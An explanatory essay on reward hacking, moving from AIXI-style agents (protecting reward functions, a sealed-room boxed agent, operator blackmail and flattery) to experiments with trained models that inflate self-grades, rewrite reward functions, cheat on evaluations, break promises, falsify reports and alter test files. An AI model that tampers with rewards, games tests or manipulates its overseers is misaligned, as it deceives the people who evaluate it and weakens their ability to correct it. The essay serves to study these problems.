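| Current function, planning for later changes | Avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Neither avoids the user nor edits the function, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The agent that anticipates changes to its reward function protects the function, because it would stop gathering rocks if corrected. The agent that ignores such changes plans as though it would always have its present function, so it has no reason to take a detour around the user. After the correction, it starts planning with the new function. Designers have to choose between an agent that guards its reward function against accidents and one that lets them change it.

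These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could read the function, the agent might edit it to persuade them that it was willing to cooperate. An agent that ignores possible changes to its reward function also doesn't prepare for corrections it could have predicted.

Everitt and Hutter consider two designs that do prepare for corrections. One agent tries to maximise the function its user intends, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. The other predicts how the user would have updated the function if the agent had followed some safe, fixed policy, and maximises the resulting function. Neither agent gains by pushing the user towards an easier goal. Both may still have an incentive to seek more information, and Everitt and Hutter worry that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to get it.

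A protected reward function can still receive false inputs, such as pictures of diamonds taped to a camera. Everitt and Hutter, building on Hibbard's work, base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that tapes up a picture knows it did so, and doesn't believe it has found a diamond. But the reward function must be able to read those beliefs. One model might store 90 percent confidence in a diamond as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, the same belief could earn the opposite reward. The agent therefore has to judge the future with its current model as well as its current reward function.

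### AIXI with a general utility function

Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI so that it can maximise something other than reward. They kept the universal mixture of environments but replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function *u* that assigns a number to every possible history. The environment no longer needs to output rewards, only observations. Because some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts, the function may also have to assign a value to histories that end, which reopens the question of whether such an ending means death.

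Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button in cycle *t*, and 0 if it never presses it. Waiting one more cycle before pressing always gives slightly more utility, so there is no best time to press, and an agent that waits forever gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function *u* to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough must have almost the same utility. They show that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

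They were partly motivated by safety, since they want designers to be able to specify an agent's goal separately from the rest of the agent. Their extension makes it possible to define a safer AIXI, but it doesn't supply the utility function that would make AIXI safer. The discounted sum of rewards is one of the utility functions they allow, and an AIXI that used it would have the same reasons to hack as the original. A function that only checks the observations for pictures of a tidy house would lead AIXI to use the delusion box. To make AIXI's goal depend on the house itself, the designers would need a function that infers the state of the house from the history. Hibbard's agent does this by looking for the house in its single most probable model, whereas AIXI uses a mixture of infinitely many programs, most of which have no part labelled "house".

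### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, keeps the reward but changes the agent's circumstances. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. They work in episodes of limited length. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining cycle.

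BoMAI maximizes only the reward in its current episode. Suppose an episode lasts 100 cycles and honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, for a total of 60. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after 20 cycles and take over a power station on its behalf, it earns only 12 for that episode. The takeover could bring enormous rewards in later episodes, which AIXI with a long horizon would count but BoMAI doesn't.

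The room has to be very well sealed. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the boxes. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the machine. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and his coauthors judge the operator's job to be much less dangerous than coal mining, and think a nation or a large company could afford the setup.

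#### How it learns, and what it might believe

An agent with such a short horizon would have little reason to explore, so a human mentor sometimes takes over for a whole episode, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Since there is only a limited amount to learn, the chance of calling on the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, as long as the true environment and the mentor's policy are among its hypotheses. They conjecture that it will do far better than the mentor.

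The sealed room alone doesn't make the agent safe, because the agent might misunderstand where its reward comes from. As with the box and the camera, its history may fit two hypotheses, that the reward is what the operator enters and that it is the number in a certain memory cell. If the agent believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the cell, believing that the change would count towards the present episode.

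BoMAI's starting weights are meant to rule this out. They penalise a hypothesis for the memory it needs to predict events during an episode, multiplying its weight by a factor β below 1 for each extra unit. With β at 0.5, 20 extra units reduce the starting weight to about a millionth. An accurate model of the room doesn't have to simulate the outside world while the door is shut, because it can compute what happened there between episodes. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track them as they happen, which should take more memory.

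Under the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to models in which interfering with the outside world could raise its current reward approaches 0 as β does. The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of that kind needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter compared neural networks that had performed well on ten standard control tasks. The widest layer ranged from 8 units on a task with three state variables to 1,600 on one with 24. They present this only as a sign that people could test the assumption. The support is weak because the networks came from different programmers and none of the comparisons involved one environment contained inside another.

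A very small β weakens the guarantee on how soon the agent can stop relying on its mentor, because the true model also needs memory and a heavy penalty lowers its starting weight. The theorem doesn't cover the period before BoMAI settles on a safe model. Only an informal argument covers that period: BoMAI would learn early on that an open door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

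#### What the room leaves open

The operator is still in the room with BoMAI, and the agent can try to influence the rewards the operator gives. If the operator asks it to solve a problem, BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether it is. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter don't regard this as dangerous, because people could discover the mistake and try again. They suggest asking for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. The agent wouldn't defend its earlier proposal, because it would already have received the reward for it.

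"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to harm the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. The paper replies that BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This reply doesn't address flattery, which needs no help from outside. The room makes it pointless for BoMAI to seize power for the sake of reward, but BoMAI can still benefit from persuading the operator to give it a reward it doesn't deserve.

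The design also makes the agent considerably less useful. BoMAI can write a research proposal but can't clear a table, and it has no reason to start work whose benefits would come only in a later episode. Each operator stays locked in until the episode ends. Like AIXI, the agent needs far more computation than any computer could provide.

### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* leaves the agent in the open world but changes how it handles uncertainty. AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, while the pessimistic agent considers only the most probable ones, enough to make up a chosen share of the total probability. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses, then picks the policy for which that figure is highest. A larger share makes the agent more pessimistic.

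Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle under every hypothesis. Covering the camera with a picture of a 1 would earn 1 per cycle under a hypothesis with probability 0.7 and 0 under another with probability 0.3. AIXI expects 0.7 per cycle from the picture, so it covers the camera. A pessimistic agent that must consider hypotheses with a combined probability of at least 90 percent includes both. Its worst case is 0 with the picture and 0.6 with honest work, so it keeps working.

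A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it can hand a decision to a human mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's while it asks for help less and less. They also prove, given an assumption about its hypotheses, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not cause any kind of event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, which is useful if nobody has thought of the hack.

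The same caution makes the agent slow to find better methods that its mentor has never used. It also gives much less protection against a hack that has already occurred. If a teacher once held a 1 in front of the camera to test it, and nothing bad followed, the agent would have seen the trick work. After enough such tests, the agent could have no plausible hypothesis in which covering the camera does worse than honest work.

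## Whether the analysis applies to trained AI systems

Every agent discussed so far, from AIXI to the pessimistic agent, has a goal specified in its definition, but a trained neural network does not. Engineers use reward to adjust the network's weights until it does what they want, but this doesn't settle what the finished network aims at, or whether it aims at anything.

In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, the network produces an output, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm compares the score with a running average. If the average is 0.5, a score of 0.9 makes similar outputs more likely and a score of 0.3 makes them less likely. AIXI receives its reward as part of each percept, but in REINFORCE the reward goes to the training algorithm, and the network may never receive it as input.

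A trained system that hacks its reward might be seeking reward, as AIXI does, or repeating behaviour that training reinforced. The difference matters most in new situations, where a reward-seeker would try any hack it expected to increase its reward, while a system repeating old behaviour would use only hacks similar to those that worked in training.

### Why reward might not be the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training is unlikely to produce a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because it changes the network whether or not reward is one of the network's goals.

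Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. As it does so, its network is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so each press strengthens that processing. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason it would then want to press the button, since its training never strengthened a desire for button presses.

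One objection is that training selects networks that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people have other aims.

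Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that they don't apply to realistic agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. Training can't reinforce a hack that the network has never tried, but AIXI's formula can assign a high value to an untried hack.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a human example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would score the drug highly, but people choose plans by what they have learned to value. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, and Byrnes compares doing so to editing one's own reward function to match one's values.

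Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, because an AI system that edited its reward function would be hard for its programmers to predict. Taking naltrexone is in effect reward tampering by somebody who isn't seeking reward. Similarly, the researcher Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, argues that an AI might take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its aims. So even if Turner is right about the aims of trained systems, they could still have a reason to tamper.

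Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward but doubts that any real system becomes more like AIXI as training continues. However, in the 2022 essay Turner had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which has already been trained on text about rewards. Turner also allowed that training on very different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward because such thoughts are useful in every task.

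Other critics think the argument covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do produce systems that aim at reward. A reader commenting on Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* observed that programs like AlphaGo choose moves partly by a search that maximises reward directly.

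### Why long and varied training might produce reward-seekers

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on embeddedness, expects varied tasks to matter more as training changes. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), he concedes that models probably use context-specific rules of thumb on very short tasks, but argues that planning to maximise reward has a greater advantage on longer and more diverse ones. For example, a habit of making software tests pass helps with programming but not with negotiation, whereas working out what the grader wants helps with both. Turner answered that such training selects equally strongly for doing each of the rewarded activities.

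Wyeth's other argument is about continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use. Today's models mostly don't receive rewards while in use. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth expects companies to give models weeks-long tasks and update their weights many times during each one. A capable system could probably tell from the updates how well it was doing, and developers might simply show it its rewards. It would then receive rewards for as long as it was in use, as AIXI does.

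Wyeth lists three ways in which a system trained like this could still end up pursuing something other than reward:

1. Deployment differs from training. If rewards no longer change the weights in the same way, whatever the system learned to pursue may stop making sense.
2. The system reflects on itself as it becomes more intelligent and stops caring about reward, perhaps after realising that rewards are just part of physics. It might keep earning them only until it had a chance to act on its new aims.
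3. The system never cared about reward. It pursued a substitute that matched reward closely for a long time, until some change in the world separated them.

After discussions with Michael Cohen, Wyeth came to take the second and especially the third less seriously. Wyeth asks why a new year or a new president would suddenly change what a system pursues without also breaking its abilities. On this view, a network that generalises well enough to be dangerous should also generalise well in pursuing reward. Cohen wrote in the same discussion that a mismatch between reward and a highly advanced agent's aims is possible but unlikely.

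This argument works well against a strange substitute goal that depends on the date, but less well against a natural one. A programming system that cared about passing tests would have a simple aim that didn't interfere with its abilities. It would act differently from a reward maximiser only when somebody offered it reward without passed tests, or passed tests without reward. Similarly, people who refuse addictive drugs aren't less capable because they refuse them. Wyeth admits to being confused about parts of the question, and adds that a system that pursued something else while competing successfully with reward maximisers would not be a reason for hope.

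In July 2026 Wyeth and colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI and tries to apply the results to language models. Its premise is that reinforcement learning agents that keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. In the announcement, the founders say that this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and that they are unsure how closely real agents would approach AIXI or by what route. They also don't know how best to model agents that reason about themselves, or how limited computing power affects a preference for simple hypotheses.

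A reader of the announcement argued that although one can define a series of ever stronger agents that converge to something like AIXI, the systems companies actually train won't necessarily do so. Companies use reward to communicate what they want. They have settled on pretraining followed by short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel, and the reader expects them to keep this method because it works well for that purpose. The premise of AIXI Labs therefore depends partly on whether companies change how they train, which can't be predicted from theorems about AIXI.

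### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control of their reward. It trained them with REINFORCE to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** An outside measure of accuracy determined the reward.
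- **Honest:** The model also graded its own answer, but accuracy still determined the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** The model's grade was its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the selfgrade condition, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades in the selfgrade condition exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can inflate its grades and still solve most problems correctly.

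In the honest condition, grades for summaries still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55. Some of this gap, which the researchers call overconfidence, may arise because they measured accuracy by word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The comparison between the conditions is more informative, because the prompts were the same and only the effect of the grade differed.

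This is closer to tampering than to gaming, because the same summary received more reward when the model reported a higher grade. But the experimenters had given the model access to its reward channel, so it did not have to discover a hack.

The study also proves that an agent that maximises reward would always choose the top grade in a setting like this. The experiment doesn't show that the models were such agents. REINFORCE made high grades more likely whenever a model happened to write one, and it would do the same to a model with no concept of reward. The researchers could have tested for this by convincing a trained model that low grades now earned more. A model that sought reward would start giving itself low grades, while one that had only learned to write high grades would keep writing them.

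### Tampering and gaming that nobody taught directly

In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, to test whether the models would go beyond what they had practised. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 percent of trials in new environments. Neither retraining the models not to game tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

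Rewriting a reward function is clearly tampering, and the models weren't just repeating an act that had worked before. But the low rate counts against calling them reward optimizers in Turner's sense, since those would reliably choose the reward. The review also notes that the training was artificial and models might not develop the behaviour under natural conditions.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that models can also game a task without any training on it. It converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text. These small test environments score an agent on a hidden safety objective as well as its observed reward. Leading models got high observed reward in several of them while failing the hidden objective. In one environment, a model looked safe only because it had misunderstood the rules.

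The researchers then trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on these tasks, but this didn't fix the problem. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they found the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't help. This is task gaming, and the training results look more like repetition than reward-seeking. AIXI would have kept exploring as long as it expected to gain from the information.

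### Cheating by frontier models

Larger models often cheat on difficult software tasks. In 2025, METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, tried adding different instructions to a task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Instruction | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 80% |
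| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |

The instructions made little difference. A system that tried to do what its users wanted should have responded to them. A reward-seeker that thought its score wouldn't suffer might ignore them, as might a system with a strong habit of hacking, so the table doesn't show which of these METR was dealing with.

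METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In some cases, the model extracted hidden information about how its answer would be scored.

The cheating made it hard to measure the model's ability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

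| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Even the first estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and METR considered none of the three figures robust.

Looking up hidden information is task gaming, because the tests still score the answer in the usual way. This doesn't show why the model does so. The evaluation gave the model no training reward, so the model may have been acting on habits from earlier training, or it may have cared about a score it believed someone was keeping. METR also thinks prompt wording can affect the cheating rate.

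Other results in Rogero's survey suggest that models were pursuing a result, not just following a fixed habit. When developers block one way of finding the answers, models often look for another. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their own tests. The result they were pursuing could have been a pass on the test and not the reward. The case also shows that task gaming can do serious harm even if the reward channel stays intact.

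Counting hacks doesn't settle whether stronger models are becoming more like AIXI. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, though each had exceptions among one company's models, and a third in which more capable models hacked less. A capable model has more ways to cheat but also less need to, because it can solve more tasks honestly.

Rogero also describes an Anthropic finding that fits Turner's view of reward. Models that learned to hack their rewards in training became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. These side effects became less common when the developers told the models during training that hacking was acceptable. The hacks still earned reward, but the models learned something different from them. Such an instruction would not change what AIXI pursues.

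### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the best evidence on what trained systems pursue. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers gave models false beliefs in which the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions.

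To give each model these beliefs, they trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what different parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. A prompt stating the beliefs might have led a model to recognise the test or disbelieve the claim.

Changing only the belief about the grader wasn't enough. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. So the researchers made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred a style *f* and that another party, such as the users, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

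$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader prefers } f)-R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

where *R* is how often each copy uses style *f*. A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. A model that always used double quotes out of habit would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most cases. They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) from OpenAI's capabilities-focused training of o3, which included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader more than earlier ones did. Choices between other parties changed much less.

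The researchers also ran tests in which honesty conflicted with completing the task. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

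The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

This is evidence of reward-seeking, because a fixed habit of breaking promises wouldn't depend so strongly on what the model believed about its grader. The model was choosing what it thought the grader wanted, which is neither gaming nor tampering in the usual sense. The evidence doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or for another reason, such as avoiding changes to its weights, but the definition of reward-seeking covers both.

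#### Models that had learned to tamper

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to alter the files that tested their code. This is tampering, because the same code earns a different reward once those files are altered.

Beliefs about the grader shifted the choice of coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 86 points in the version that had learned to tamper. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so the model had learned something more general than how to alter them.

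For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. So a model can learn to tamper with its reward without becoming a strong reward-seeker. The comparison between the two models is rough, though, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have been less relevant to Kimi.

#### Limits of the method

The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The models also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the version of o3 that the public used. The researchers had to refine their documents many times to get reliable results, and a more capable model might notice that somebody had planted its beliefs.

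Evidence from inside other models supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to hack from those that are not, increasingly so as training goes on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

### The test that is still missing

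AIXI pursues the number on its reward channel, which is different from a grader's approval, just as the camera in Cohen's example is different from the magic box it films. To find out whether a trained system also pursues the number, researchers would have to vary the number and the approval separately. They could make a model believe that it can change the recorded score after the grader has judged its work, and that the grader would disapprove of the change.

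| What the system does in general | If it believes the grader's preferences have changed | If it can safely raise the recorded score against the grader's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what training rewarded | Behaves as before | Does so only if it resembles a hack that worked in training |
| Follows its developers' intentions | Behaves as before | Leaves the score alone |
| Seeks the grader's approval | Follows the new preferences | Leaves the score alone |
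| Seeks the recorded reward, as AIXI does | Follows the new preferences if they determine the score | Raises the score |

The late o3 checkpoint resembles the last two rows in the middle column. None of these experiments provides beliefs and choices for the last column that would distinguish the grader's approval from the recorded number. Denison and colleagues gave models a chance to tamper, but the models almost always declined, and the experiment didn't vary the models' beliefs.

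A full test would also have to make the system choose, in many unfamiliar settings, between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. If it reliably chose reward, and changed its method whenever it learned that something else controlled the reward, the AIXI analysis would describe it well. But a system that sought reward only to protect another goal might behave the same way. Researchers could try to detect such a system by making it believe that the reward would not affect its future.

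### Which results carry over anyway

Some results about AIXI don't depend on whether a trained system seeks reward. For example, training in an unhackable environment can't reinforce a hack. But the network may learn to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, and keep pursuing it in environments where it no longer does. AIXI doesn't have this problem because its goal is fixed, though Wyeth points out that an AIXI with badly chosen starting weights on its hypotheses could persistently misidentify the source of reward and behave similarly.

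In a hackable environment, training can reinforce a hack once the network has tried it. A pretrained model may try one early because it has already learned a great deal about computers and tests. Software environments are especially vulnerable because an agent that can edit and run code may be able to reach the files used to grade its work.

Hutter's argument that the risk of death would deter hacking applies less easily to trained AI systems. A model trained on short, separate episodes may give little weight to distant rewards, and a model that hacks as a learned habit doesn't evaluate the consequences at all. If continual learning gave models a long future of rewards to protect, the deterrent would become more relevant, but so would the incentive to defend a successful hack.
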